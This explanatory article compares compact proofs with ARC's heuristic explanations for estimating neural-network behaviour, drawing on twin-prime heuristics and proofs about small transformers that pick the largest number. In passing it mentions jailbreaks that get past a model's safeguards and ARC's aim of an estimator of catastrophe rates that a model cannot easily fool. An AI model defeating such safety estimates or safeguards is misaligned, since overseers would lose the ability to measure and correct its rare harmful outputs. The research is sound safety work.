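# Do heuristic explanations of neural networks escape the length problem of compact proofs?

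## Proofs, heuristic explanations and five costs to compare

A neural network is a long calculation whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers called weights. These are set by training rather than by hand, with small adjustments repeated until the outputs are good. The trained network often works very well, but it comes with no specification from which to predict its behaviour on untried inputs. People who want assurances about a network can test it or derive its behaviour from the weights.

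Compact proofs and heuristic explanations are two forms of such a derivation. A compact proof guarantees a minimum level of performance for a network, and checking it takes much less computation than running the network on every input. A heuristic explanation estimates the same performance without certainty, assuming that the weights contain no regularities that would change the answer beyond those someone has pointed out. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) explains why the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of making AI systems safe, considers provable guarantees unworkable for large networks and has turned to heuristic explanations instead. It is less clear that heuristic explanations take less work overall, since the effort saved on a proof might be needed to find the explanation or to decide whether to trust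 it.

### Rare outputs and sampling

A developer can estimate how often a language model will write something dangerous by sampling, which means running the model on randomly drawn inputs and counting the dangerous outputs. This works for common behaviour but not for rare behaviour. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) explains that if the probability of the output is far below 1/n, where n is the number of runs, the count is almost always zero. The developer then can't tell whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

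The difference matters once enough people use the model. At a billion requests a day, an output with probability 10⁻¹⁰ turns up about every ten days, and one with probability 10⁻²⁰ about once in 270 million years. As *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) puts it, large-scale use can make low-probability events "eventual certainties". Rare inputs that trigger bad behaviour also become much more likely when someone is looking for them. Wu and Hilton give the example of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards.

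A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using its weights and passes a new list, called activations, to the next layer. An input distribution D gives every possible input x a probability. M(x) is the network's output on x, and f is a score that equals 1 when the output has some property and 0 when it does not. We are interested in the average score over D, written E[f(M(x))]. This average is the probability of a dangerous output if f marks dangerous outputs, or the network's accuracy if f marks correct answers.

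Sampling is the baseline that any cleverer method has to beat. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the expected squared error of an estimate from 1/ε² runs as ε² times the variance of the score. For a rare output of probability p, the variance is very nearly p, so the typical error is ε√p, and getting within ten percent of the truth takes about 100/p runs. This is a hundred billion runs when p is 10⁻⁹, though a hundred are enough for an output that occurs half the time. Sampling is still a strong competitor because it requires no understanding of the network, and random samples are very probably representative whatever the weights contain.

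A reliable estimate of how often a model produces rare outputs could be used directly in training if it took little compute. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) describes ARC's plan to estimate the frequency of catastrophe with an estimator that a model cannot easily fool, and then to train the model until the estimate is acceptably small.

### What a proof of performance is

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves lower bounds on a trained network's average score. Each proof has two parts. The first is a computation that takes the network's weights and returns a number b. The second is a mathematical argument that, for any weights, b is no higher than the true average score. Together they prove that this particular network scores at least b. A computation with this guarantee is called sound.

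The mathematical argument is tiny next to the weights, so Gross and colleagues measure the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations needed to run the computation that checks the bound. They measure tightness by dividing the bound by the true score, so a proved bound of 50 percent for a network with 99.9 percent accuracy has a tightness of about one half.

Two proofs are always available. The brute-force proof runs the network on every possible input and computes the exact average. It is tight but impractically long for any realistic network. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each extra token multiplies the number of possible inputs by the size of the vocabulary. The small models that Wu and Hilton used have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, which gives about 7 × 10⁴⁶ possible inputs of only ten tokens. The trivial proof is very short but loose.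 It uses only the fact that accuracy cannot be negative to show that accuracy is at least 0 percent, without running the network.

It is possible to move between the two without any insight into the network. In AXRP's *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), a podcast interview, Gross points out that running a perfectly accurate network on half the inputs proves an accuracy of at least 50 percent, and that the proven accuracy rises in proportion to the share of inputs tested. To improve on this trade-off, a proof has to use some knowledge of how the network arrives at its answers, as Gross and colleagues found when they wrote proofs about a small transformer, the type of network behind language models. Where that knowledge runs out, the proof has to assume that the unexplained parts of the network take whatever values would hurt performance most.

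Bounds on the probability of rare outputs have to be extremely tight. A proof that a model behaves harmlessly at least 99 percent of the time bounds its rate of harmful behavior at 1 percent. If the true rate is 10⁻⁹, that bound is too high by a factor of ten million, even though 99 percent would be an excellent lower bound on accuracy.

### Counting twin primes without a proof

Mathematicians have long made good estimates of things they cannot prove. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) uses one of these, an estimate of the number of twin primes below one million, as the model for reasoning about networks. Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13.

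Around a large number n, the chance that a randomly picked number is prime is about 1/ln n; this is the prime number theorem. The chance that n and n + 2 are both prime is extraordinarily hard to work out. A person with no idea how the two events are related can still guess, by treating them as unrelated and multiplying: 1/ln n times 1/ln n. This default is the presumption of independence. It says that if nothing is known about a connection between two quantities, one should estimate as if there were none, and revise if a connection comes to light. Adding up 1/(ln n)² over all the numbers up to one million gives about 6,250 pairs. (The shortcut of dividing a million by the square of its own logarithm gives only about 5,240, because primes are more common among the smaller numbers.)

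The true count is 8,169, so the guess is too low by nearly a quarter. It is too low because the two events are related through divisibility by small primes. Maynard (2019), in *On the Twin Prime Conjecture*, goes through the correction one prime at a time. Two independent numbers are both odd with probability 1/4, but n and n + 2 are both odd with probability 1/2, because n + 2 is odd whenever n is. That doubles the estimate. The probability that 3 divides neither of two independent numbers is 4/9, but for n and n + 2 it is only 1/3, because n has to avoid two of the three possible remainders. This multiplies the estimate by 3/4. Each odd prime p contributes a factor of (1 − 2/p)/(1 − 1/p)². The product over all primes is twice the twin prime constant. Caldwell (2021), in *An Amazing Prime Heuristic*, gives that constant as approximately 0.6601618, so the full correction is a factor of about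 1.32.

| Primes accounted for | Total correction | Estimated pairs below one million | Difference from the true 8,169 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 6,247 | −1,922 |
| 2 | 2 | 12,494 | +4,325 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.5 | 9,370 | +1,201 |
| 2, 3 and 5 | 1.406 | 8,785 | +616 |
| 2, 3, 5 and 7 | 1.367 | 8,541 | +372 |
| all | 1.320 | 8,248 | +79 |

With every small prime included, the estimate is within one percent. The remaining gap of 79 is about what chance would produce. If twin primes occurred at random at the predicted rate, the count would typically differ from the prediction by about 90, the square root of 8,248.

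The second row of the table corrects for the fact that primes above 2 are odd. This is the most important of all the corrections, yet anyone who stopped there would have had a worse estimate than someone who had noticed nothing. Christiano and colleagues do not expect any heuristic method to avoid this problem. A valid argument can move an estimate away from the truth until further arguments bring it back.

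Reasoning of this kind is defeasible, so its conclusion stands only until someone points out something relevant that it left out. The resulting revision can be large. Christiano and colleagues describe a variation that counts pairs n and n + 1 that are both prime. The presumption of independence again gives about 6,250 pairs below one million, and it gives probability 1 to there being infinitely many. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. Christiano and colleagues therefore separate two kinds of uncertainty. The first is chance, which the calculation can express. For example, it predicts about one twin pair between 10,000 and 10,100, but finding none or three would not be surprising. The second is the possibility that the calculation has left out a connection, which its probabilities do not include.

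Mathematicians have made much slower progress on the same question with proofs. Counting the twin primes up to one million is a brute-force proof for that limit, but nobody has proved even that there are infinitely many twin primes. The best result in early September 2026 was that infinitely many pairs of primes lie no more than 186 apart, according to *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*, a report by 韩 (2026) for the newspaper *China Science Daily*. Maynard cites a proved upper bound on the number of twin primes up to a large limit, which is about 3.4 times the heuristic prediction. The heuristic estimate needs to account only for the connections that people have noticed, while a proof also has to rule out all the others, which usually takes quite different techniques.

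### The same reasoning inside a network

ARC wants to estimate the behaviour of networks using what it calls heuristic explanations. A heuristic explanation describes some structure in the weights and gives a best guess that assumes there is no other structure. In ARC's example, a detector flags an output as catastrophic only when three conditions all hold. If each condition holds for one input in a million and the three are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the probability of each condition separately takes about three million runs, whereas sampling for the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸.

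This estimate assumes that the detector's three conditions are independent. If the same strange inputs set off all three, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. One in a million is also the best upper bound that anyone could prove from the three separate rates, because a proof may not presume independence.

Such an estimate differs from sampling in its logic as well as its speed. ARC calls an estimate mechanistic when it is deduced from the network's structure, and gives an extreme example. Suppose an explanation of a network suggests an average output of 0, but someone runs the network on a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator would count those hundred inputs as 1 and leave all the others at 0, because no structural reason connects them. If the input has twenty binary digits, and so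 about a million possible values, the estimate is roughly 0.0001. This seems unreasonable, and if the network does always output 1, the estimate is badly wrong until someone supplies the reason. ARC accepts this because it wants the estimate to rest on reasons, which may still hold where there are too few samples to show anything.

Heuristic arguments also accumulate differently from proofs. A single valid proof settles a question, and a program that checks proofs gives no answer until it receives one. Christiano and colleagues instead imagine a program that takes in a set of arguments and always has a best guess. If one person finds a reason to raise the estimate and another finds a reason to lower it, the program can use both.

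### Five costs

The claim that heuristic explanations are "shorter" than proofs could refer to any of at least five costs, and reducing one need not reduce the others.

- The size of the written explanation. The mathematical argument in a compact proof fits on a few pages. ARC expects the explanation of a network to be possibly as large as the network and just as unreadable to people, and conjectures that it need not be much larger.
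- The time to run or check it. For a proof this is proof length. For a heuristic explanation it is the time an algorithm needs to turn the weights and the explanation into an estimate, and ARC's target is to take no longer than sampling would for the same error.
- The time to find it. In the interview with AXRP, Gross says that "compact" describes proofs that are quick to check, and that the months someone spends studying the network normally do not count.
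- The effort of making sure that nothing was missed. A proof includes this in the checking, since no later discovery about the network can overturn a valid bound. For heuristic explanations, ARC hopes to reach robust conclusions "by having searched thoroughly enough for structure", which leaves open how much searching is enough.
- The error that remains. With a proof, the truth lies on the safe side of the bound, however far away. A heuristic estimate can miss in either direction, through chance or through structure that nobody noticed.

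It is easy to eliminate some of these by increasing another. ARC noticed that its own first attempt to state what it wanted allowed an explanation to consist of just the correct answer. Such an explanation would be a few digits long, take no time to run and have no error, but finding it would be as hard as solving the original problem.

Finding an explanation is also a separate task from verifying it, since someone may find the right explanation quickly and have no way of knowing that it is complete. For twin primes, computers can at least check the formula independently by counting the pairs, and Maynard compares it with exact counts up to 10¹⁵. Sampling cannot feasibly provide the same check for rare outputs, whose probabilities developers most need to estimate.

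Giving up proof removes the need to bound the worst that the unexplained parts of a network could do. That should reduce the time to run or check an explanation, and perhaps the error that remains. The question is which of the five costs fall when proof is given up, which rise, and whether those that rise grow as fast with network size as proof length did.

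## Experiments: shorter proofs of a small transformer's accuracy

Gross and colleagues measured the trade-off between proof length and tightness on a transformer small enough to run on every possible input. The model reads four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and has to output the largest. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so every proved bound can be compared with the model's exact accuracy. The researchers trained 151 of these models from different random starting weights, each on 384,000 random sequences (under 2.5 percent of all possible inputs). On average, the models answer 99.92 percent of all inputs correctly. The researchers then wrote 102 proof strategies and ran them on every model.

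### How the model picks the largest number

The model has one layer with a single attention head, the component that lets a transformer move information between positions in its input. It represents each number as a list of 32 values. At the last of the four positions, the attention head gives every position a score, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to average the contributions of the four numbers. The model then produces 64 output scores, one for each possible answer, and the answer with the highest score is chosen.

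The model has so few parts that its weight matrices can be multiplied together in advance. This gives three 64-by-64 tables that describe nearly everything the model does. The attention table holds a score for each pair of a last number and a number it could attend to. The copying table shows how much each attended number raises or lowers each of the 64 answers. The direct table shows how the last number affects the answers when bypassing the attention head. Two much smaller tables cover the effects of a number's position.

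The score in the attention table hardly depends on the last number, and it rises by about 1.24 each time the attended number increases by one. Because the weights are exponential in the scores, each such increase multiplies the weight by about 3.4. So if the largest number is 52 and the next largest is 51, then 52 gets about three quarters of the weight. If the next largest is 48, then 52 gets over 99 percent.

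The copying table then raises the score of the number attended to, such as 52, more than that of any other answer. This fails for numbers below about 7, but that hardly matters because all four numbers are that small in only about 0.01 percent of inputs. The direct table and the position tables have very little effect.

Interpretability researchers usually test such an explanation by ablation, which means removing or replacing whatever the explanation leaves out and checking that the model still works. When Gross and colleagues set the effect of position on attention to zero, average accuracy went from 99.92 to 99.93 percent. This is good evidence for the explanation, but a proof can't use it, because the position effects in the real model are not zero. A proof has to assume the worst about whatever is unexplained, which the researchers describe as a "pessimal ablation". A short proof has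 to take the worst case over many inputs at once, and it is hard to do this without assuming something far worse than the model ever does.

### From 140 trillion operations to two million

The brute-force proof takes about 2⁴⁷ operations, or 140 trillion. A proof about four million times shorter relies on the fact that the attention head computes a weighted average. In the input 17, 8, 52, 30, for example, both 17 and 8 can push the model toward a wrong answer, but a mixture of the two can't push harder than the worse of them would alone. So it is enough to check sequences that contain the largest number, the last number and copies of at most one other number, in the worst possible order. If the model is right on every simplified version of an input, it must also be right on the input itself. There are at most 64³ ways to choose the three numbers, about 262,000, which is why Gross and colleagues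 call the proof cubic. The whole proof takes 2²⁵ operations (34 million) and shows that the average accuracy is at least 95.31 percent. This is below the true figure because the proof counts an input as a failure if the model fails on any simplified version of it, even if the model gets the input itself right.

A shorter proof can't go through all the triples. The sub-cubic proofs rely on how quickly attention falls off below the largest number. In the model the researchers examined most closely, attending to the largest number typically puts the right answer at least 7 points ahead of any other. A different number can typically reduce that lead by up to 43 points, before accounting for the smaller attention it receives. With that included, a number one below the largest can reduce the lead by about 13 points, which could still erase it. At three below, the reduction is about 1 point, and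 at four below about 0.3. So if all the other numbers are a few steps below the largest, it barely matters what they are, and the proof can assume the worst about all of them together. If any are closer, the proof counts the input as a failure, which gives up about 6.9 percent of inputs.

The required gap depends on the input, so someone has to compute a table of gaps before the proof can use it. The simplest way to do this takes longer than the brute-force proof, although Gross and colleagues expect it would be very easy to speed up. This work doesn't count toward proof length, so even in this tiny model, some of the computation saved on checking the proof is spent finding it instead.

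The sub-cubic proofs also lose accuracy by taking the worst case of each component separately. Suppose one component adds 10 points for even numbers and subtracts 10 for odd ones, and another does the reverse. The total is always zero, but a proof that finds each component's minimum separately gets −20, because it uses an odd number for one and an even number for the other. Moving the average of one component into the other before taking the minima reduces this loss. This barely lengthens the proof and raises the bound from 34.9 to 70.2 percent.

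The table gives averages over the 151 models, with operations and unexplained dimensions (a measure of how much a proof leaves unexplained) rounded to powers of two.

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy | Failure rate it allows | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 0.08% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.31% | 4.69% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 29.8% | 2¹³ |
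| Sub-cubic without the averaging trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 65.1% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, attention table approximated | 2²² | 67.5% | 32.5% | 2¹² |
| Sub-cubic, attention and direct tables approximated | 2²¹ | 61.0% | 39.0% | 2¹³ |
| Attention table approximated without multiplying its matrices | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 68.4% | 2¹² |
| The same, with the direct table also approximated | 2²¹ | 28.3% | 71.7% | 2¹³ |

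The approximations in the lower rows hardly shorten the proof at this size, but with them the computation needed for the attention and direct tables would grow more slowly as the model gets larger. The researchers found no such reduction for the copying table, which they still had to multiply out in full. They connect this with not understanding how the underlying matrices combine to do the copying.

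The cubic proof allows a failure rate of 4.7 percent, nearly sixty times the true rate of about 0.08 percent. Sampling a thousand random inputs would typically turn up one failure or none, which is enough to put the rate below half a percent with 95 percent confidence. The gap between the proof's bound and the true rate would matter even more for rare outputs. It comes from the proof's simplifications, so a model that never failed would probably still get an accuracy bound well short of 100 percent.

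The proof bounds the accuracy separately on different groups of inputs, so unlike sampling, it still gives a valid bound if someone else, perhaps an adversary, chooses which inputs the model sees.

The advantage of shorter proofs over brute force grows much larger as the inputs get longer. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 models to find the largest of five, ten or twenty numbers. For twenty numbers, the brute-force proof would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which is 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof takes 2²⁹ operations and finishes in under two minutes, so it largely solves the problem of length on this task. However, its bound loosens as the inputs get longer, from 94.1 percent for five numbers to 91.4 percent for ten and 88.4 percent for twenty, while the estimated true accuracy stays above 99 percent.

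### Whether short proofs need understanding

Gross and colleagues argue that shorter proofs both require and provide more understanding of the model. They measure understanding by a proof's unexplained dimensionality, the number of separate values one would still need to look up to know the model's behaviour, assuming the structure used in the proof is right. The brute-force proof uses no structure, so it leaves 64 output scores to look up for each of 64⁴ inputs, or 64⁵ = 2³⁰ values in total. The cubic proof leaves only the entries of the five tables, which number 12,800, or roughly 2¹⁴.

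Further structure in the attention table reduces the count again. Any table is a sum of simple patterns, in each of which every row is a multiple of the same list. The strengths of these patterns are the table's singular values. In the attention table, the largest is about 7,800 and the next is only about 13. Two lists of 64 values are enough to describe the strongest pattern, while the full table has 4,096 entries.

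Across the 102 strategies, proofs with fewer unexplained dimensions tend to be shorter. The researchers call this correlation suggestive, and it is probably no more than that. A proof that looks up fewer values will usually do less arithmetic, so some correlation is expected. Much of it also comes from the enormous gap between brute force and the other strategies. Among the sub-cubic proofs, the correlation is weak. For example, approximating the attention table lowers the unexplained dimensions from 2¹³ to 2¹² but slightly increases the number of operations.

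The loss of accuracy in the bounds when the understanding is missing is more persuasive. Without the averaging trick, the proved accuracy halves. When the researchers approximated the direct table using only a generic bound based on singular values, the proved accuracy fell to 3.4 × 10⁻⁶, or about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs. That proof was still valid and short, but its bound was too low to be useful.

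The researchers also tested whether a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound when the length of the proof stays the same. Some of the proofs treat the attention table as if it consisted only of its strongest pattern. These proofs gave tighter bounds for those of the 151 models where this approximation is more accurate. In the clearest case, the strength of the leading pattern relative to the next accounted for 41 percent of the variation in tightness. For models with longer inputs or a larger vocabulary, the share was between 22 and 42 percent, so other factors evidently matter too.

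When all the strategies are pooled, the relation reverses, and more understanding goes with worse bounds. This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, where a trend within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. The strategies that use the most understanding also compress the model the most, and compression loses information. A low bound can therefore result from a poor explanation or from an attempt at a very short proof. For this reason, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which uses compact proofs to grade explanations, measures an explanation's accuracy by the bound and its simplicity by the length of the proof.

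### How small errors compound

The attention table is the product of four matrices. The inner two are 32 by 32, and the outer two connect the 64 possible numbers to the model's lists of 32 values. Multiplying them out is one of the more compute-intensive steps in the proof. A shorter proof would handle the strongest patterns in each matrix exactly and use an easily computed bound for the product of what is left. The leftovers look like noise, and their actual effect on the model is small, but it is hard to prove that the effect is small.

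A simplified example shows why. Take four 32 by 32 matrices in which every entry is either +ε or −ε, with the signs chosen at random. Each entry of their product is a sum over every path through the three inner dimensions, so it has 32 × 32 × 32 = 32,768 terms. Each term is +ε⁴ or −ε⁴. With random signs most of the terms cancel, and the typical size of the total is the square root of the number of terms:

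√32,768 × ε⁴ ≈ 181ε⁴

A proof that uses only the sizes of the entries has to allow for all the terms having the same sign, which gives a bound of 32,768ε⁴, 181 times the typical value. No smaller bound would follow from the sizes alone, because four all-positive matrices with entries of the same sizes reach this one exactly. To rule that case out, a proof has to use the signs. The obvious way is to multiply the matrices, which takes about 98,000 multiplications, whereas checking the sizes takes reading only 4,096 entries. Presuming that the signs are independent gives 181ε⁴ without multiplying the matrices, but this estimate is about 181 times too small for the all-positive matrices.

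Each additional matrix increases the ratio of the easily computed bound to the typical value by a factor of √32, or about 5.7. For L matrices of width n, the ratio is n^((L−1)/2), which is about 3 × 10¹³ for ten matrices of width 1,000. This figure only illustrates how fast worst-case bounds can deteriorate with size, because a real transformer performs other operations between its matrix multiplications.

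The real attention matrices behave much the same way. Their inner dimensions are also 32, 32 and 32, so each entry of the product is again a sum of 32,768 terms. In an appendix, Gross and colleagues try several ways of bounding the leftover part in one model. They need to know how far two entries in the same row can differ, because a difference could make the attention head put more weight on the wrong number.

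| Way of bounding the leftover part | Largest difference within a row |
|---|---|
| Multiply all four matrices and look | just under 1.85 |
| Multiply three of them and bound the last step | 5.67 |
| Multiply together the largest singular value of each matrix | about 43 |
| Bound every step without multiplying any matrices | 97 |
| Multiply together the Frobenius norms (the root of the sum of squared entries) | 2,732 |

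Raising the attended number by one changes the same scores by about 7. The true leftover is about a quarter of that, and a bound of 5.67 is still below it. With a bound of 97, the proof has to allow for noise as large as the effect of a difference of about 14 between two numbers. A bound of 2,732 corresponds to a difference of about 390, but the numbers only go up to 63.

These differences largely explain the lower half of the earlier table. Multiplying three of the four matrices gives a proved accuracy of 67.5 percent, and bounding every step gives 31.6 percent. The bound becomes trivial in the most extreme version, which keeps only the strongest pattern of each separate matrix and assumes that the leftovers combine in the worst possible way. The model and its noise are the same throughout. The bound weakens because the shorter proofs don't establish that the errors cancel.

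Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short, humanly understandable reason why such errors fail to compound. If they are right, better interpretability would not be enough to make compact proofs work, since there would be nothing more to understand about the noise. They suggest that future work might replace worst-case guarantees with heuristic guarantees about the typical case, which is the approach ARC took.

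### Two follow-ups: reordering objects and adding on a clock

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) applied compact proofs to a task for which earlier researchers had published two competing explanations. There are 120 ways to reorder five objects, and doing one reordering after another always gives one of the same 120. Mathematicians call this system a group. Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks, each with a single hidden layer, to take two reorderings and output their combination, so there are 14,400 possible inputs.

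The weights contain small sets of vectors, and each reordering only shuffles the vectors within a set. One such set is five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions. An idealised network built exactly from such sets is so symmetrical that the right answer's score exceeds the next highest by the same margin on every input, so a single run is enough to measure that margin. The proof then bounds how far the real network's outputs can be from those of the idealised one. Wherever this distance is smaller than the margin, the real network must be right.

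The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, against 2.20 seconds for brute force. This modest difference should widen for larger groups, because the proof's time grows with the square of the group's size and brute force's time grows with the cube. About half of the networks got a bound near 100 percent, and most of the others got 0 percent, although brute force showed that all of them were perfectly accurate. The proof guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks.

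Wu and colleagues could explain why many of the networks had a bound of 0 percent. In some, a vector that the explanation requires to be constant varied across neurons (the individual units of the hidden layer). In others, some of the required pairs of vectors were missing. The 55 networks with neither problem had an average bound of 91.7 percent. A proof built from one of the two earlier explanations gave a bound of 0 percent for every network, even though that explanation had identified real regularities in the weights. Wu and colleagues caution that a bad bound is only weak evidence against an explanation, because turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices, and theirs may have been more pessimistic than necessary.

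The program that computes the bound receives the explanation as a set of labels that record the role of each neuron. Wrong labels make the bound worse but don't invalidate it, so a user can accept labels from anyone, including an AI system, without checking them. However, the user can't tell from a bound of 0 percent whether the network is inaccurate or the labels just don't explain it.

The models that pick the largest of four numbers have no multilayer perceptron (MLP), the component that holds most of the weights in an ordinary transformer. An MLP is a layer of neurons that each apply ReLU, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Because of this step, the matrices on either side of the MLP can't be multiplied into a single table, which makes the MLP the main obstacle to short proofs for small transformers. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip,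 Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied an MLP with 512 neurons in a transformer that adds numbers modulo 59, so that 58 + 3 gives 2. Earlier researchers had described this layer's inputs and outputs and had checked the description by running every input.

Yip and colleagues explain what happens inside. The network represents each number by waves of a few different frequencies. Each neuron handles mainly one frequency and has its own offset φ, which says how far its wave is shifted. Adding up the neurons of one frequency k works like estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles, where each neuron supplies one rectangle. With infinitely many neurons, the sum for the inputs a and b and a possible answer c would be the integral

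∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

with φ running once around the circle. The right-hand side is largest when c equals a + b, so the correct answer gets the highest score.

The proof bounds the difference between the rectangles and the true area by going through the neurons once, instead of running the network on all 3,481 pairs of inputs. For the four frequencies in the main model, the error is provably at most 48 to 70 percent of the size of the integral, while the actual error is 3 to 5 percent. Yip and colleagues attribute the difference to cancellation. The rectangles overlap in some places and leave gaps in others, and neighbouring overlaps and gaps partly offset each other, but the researchers could not find a way to bound this effect with little computation. The random signs posed the same problem, but here it arises within a mechanism that the researchers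 otherwise understand well.

The analysis was repeated on 151 models with different random seeds. In 100 of these, every neuron used the same main frequency for its input as for its output. Those 100 models gave 358 model-frequency pairs, and in 295 of them the measured errors were all below 10 percent. For these 295 pairs, the median proven bound on the error was 40 percent, compared with 85 percent for a naive bound. These errors are for the output of one layer, so the bounds don't prove the whole model's accuracy. Such a proof would also have to carry the error through to the final answer.

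### Attempts on language models in 2026

Researchers designed all of these proofs by hand, for one kind of model and one task at a time. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to generate them automatically. A crosscoder is an additional network that learns to describe the activations in all of a model's layers as combinations of a few features from one shared list. The proof goes through the model layer by layer and keeps track of how far the crosscoder's description could be from the real activations. If εₗ is the bound on the error after layer l, then

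εₗ ≤ Kₗ · εₗ₋₁ + δₗ,

where Kₗ is the most that the layer can stretch a difference between two inputs, and δₗ is the new error that the description introduces at that layer. The old error gets multiplied at every step. If each K were 2 and each δ were 0.1, the bound would go from 0.1 to 0.3, 0.7 and 1.5 over four layers.

The researchers tried this on a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple children's stories. The bounds were informative for a single MLP layer but vacuous for the whole model. Part of the error comes from several features acting on the same neuron at once, so the researchers also trained crosscoders with a penalty on such interactions. With the penalty, the largest feature's share of a neuron's input rose from 30 to 80 percent, but the crosscoder's reconstruction of the activations got about 20 percent worse. Changing the explanation in this way makes it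 easier to prove things about, which could help, but the resulting bounds are still too loose for the full model.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, study how far the simplified networks that researchers use to interpret a language model can depart from the real one. For a sentence and the variations made by replacing its words with synonyms, they certify the largest possible difference between the real layer and its simplified replacement, but they don't prove anything about accuracy. In GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, the certified difference grows toward the later layers.

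Compounding noise could produce such a pattern even if the real differences stayed small. But when Ladner and Althoff searched for inputs that make the difference large, the differences they found also grew in the later layers, so loose bounds don't fully explain the pattern. Training the replacement with verification in mind reduced the certified difference by about 90 percent at one layer. The layers still can't be joined into a proof about the whole model, because the range of inputs verified at each layer would have to cover every output the previous layer can produce, and at the layer they tested it was about five times too small.

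Other researchers get exact guarantees by restricting the inputs. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports a verified circuit in a model of GPT-2's size. The circuit's three connections together copy the type of an opening quotation mark, and the guarantee covers a fixed list of 1,280 prompts. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) checks small transformers that convert into readable code, using a solver that searches for any input violating a logical condition. For one counting task, the solver took about 100 minutes to check inputs of total length seven. It had not finished length eight after eight hours, so the researchers ran the transformer's code on every input of that length.

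## Experiments: the same transformer explained without proof

Gabriel Wu's *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (2024) estimates how well a transformer picks the largest number, without proving anything. The transformer has the same architecture as the ones in the proof experiments, but it reads ten numbers instead of four, each between 1 and 64. ARC shared Wu's draft in June 2024 to illustrate what a heuristic explanation could look like. ARC describes the estimator as very roughly mirroring the cubic proof, but approximating the error terms that the proof bounds.

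Wu's measure differs slightly from the one used in the proofs. His "soft accuracy" is the average probability the model gives to the right answer, so a right answer with 60 percent probability counts as 0.6 instead of 1. He also considers only inputs whose ten numbers are all different, which leaves slightly under half of the possible inputs.

### How the estimator works

The estimator makes a separate estimate for each possible value of the largest number, then averages these estimates, weighted by how often each value is the largest. For inputs whose largest number is 52, for example, it first multiplies out the model's matrices exactly, which gives the same attention, copying, direct and position tables that the proofs use. For each possible last number, the tables give the attention score of 52 and the range of scores that the other nine numbers could have. Wu counts these as exact too,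 apart from rounding.

The rounding comes from how the estimator stores a quantity that varies between inputs. It sorts the possible values into ten equally likely bins and keeps only the average of each. To add two such quantities, it treats them as independent, adds every average of one to every average of the other, and sorts the 100 sums into ten new bins. It can add many similar quantities quickly by doubling the number summed, from two to four to eight.

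From the attention weights onward, every step uses the presumption of independence.

| Quantity | What the estimator presumes | What this ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight of each number | The ten attention scores are independent | The ten numbers are all different |
| Effect of a smaller number on an answer's score | A number's attention weight is unrelated to its value | Larger numbers get more attention |
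| Total score of an answer | The effects of the largest number, the other numbers and the direct table are independent | The attention weights add up to one, so more for one number means less for the rest |
| Probability of the right answer | The scores of different answers are independent | The same attention weights affect all of the scores |

The first of these presumptions is clearly false, but perhaps not very harmful. Nine numbers drawn independently from the 51 below 52 include a repeat a little over half the time, which never happens in Wu's inputs.

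The second presumption contradicts the mechanism that Gross and colleagues found, in which a 51 alongside a 52 can take about a quarter of the attention and substantially boost the wrong answer 51. The estimator allows for a smaller number taking a quarter of the attention, but it treats 3 as at least as likely as 51 to be that number. This spreads the boost over many wrong answers, which probably makes the model look more reliable than it is. Wu did not test how much each presumption contributes to the error.

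All of these presumptions are about quantities that vary with the input. The estimator needs no presumptions about the weights, because it multiplies the matrices in full. It therefore avoids the leftover noise that weakened the shortest proofs, and we can't tell from Wu's results whether presuming independence is a good substitute for the multiplications.

### How accurate it is, and how fast

For the original trained model, the estimate was 99.992 percent and the true soft accuracy was 99.990 percent. But guessing 100 percent would have been off by only 0.01 percentage points, so Wu made the task harder by creating 100 damaged versions of the model, adding random noise to every weight. He measured the soft accuracy of each on 10,000 inputs. The estimates were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average, and Wu was "somewhat satisfied" with this. He was not worried that he had picked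 a method that made the results look good, because the estimator has few settings to adjust and he had not used its results to decide how to modify it.

Some of the error may come from the rounding, since using more bins consistently lowered the estimates. Averaging within bins hides rare values. Suppose a quantity is 0 on 99 percent of inputs and 50 on the rest, and the model fails whenever the quantity exceeds 20. With ten bins, the top bin has an average of 5, so the estimator would predict no failures. More bins would help, but by Wu's formula for the running time, doubling the number to twenty would make the affected steps take about five times as long. Bins of equal probability are therefore badly suited to rare outputs, at least in this simple form.

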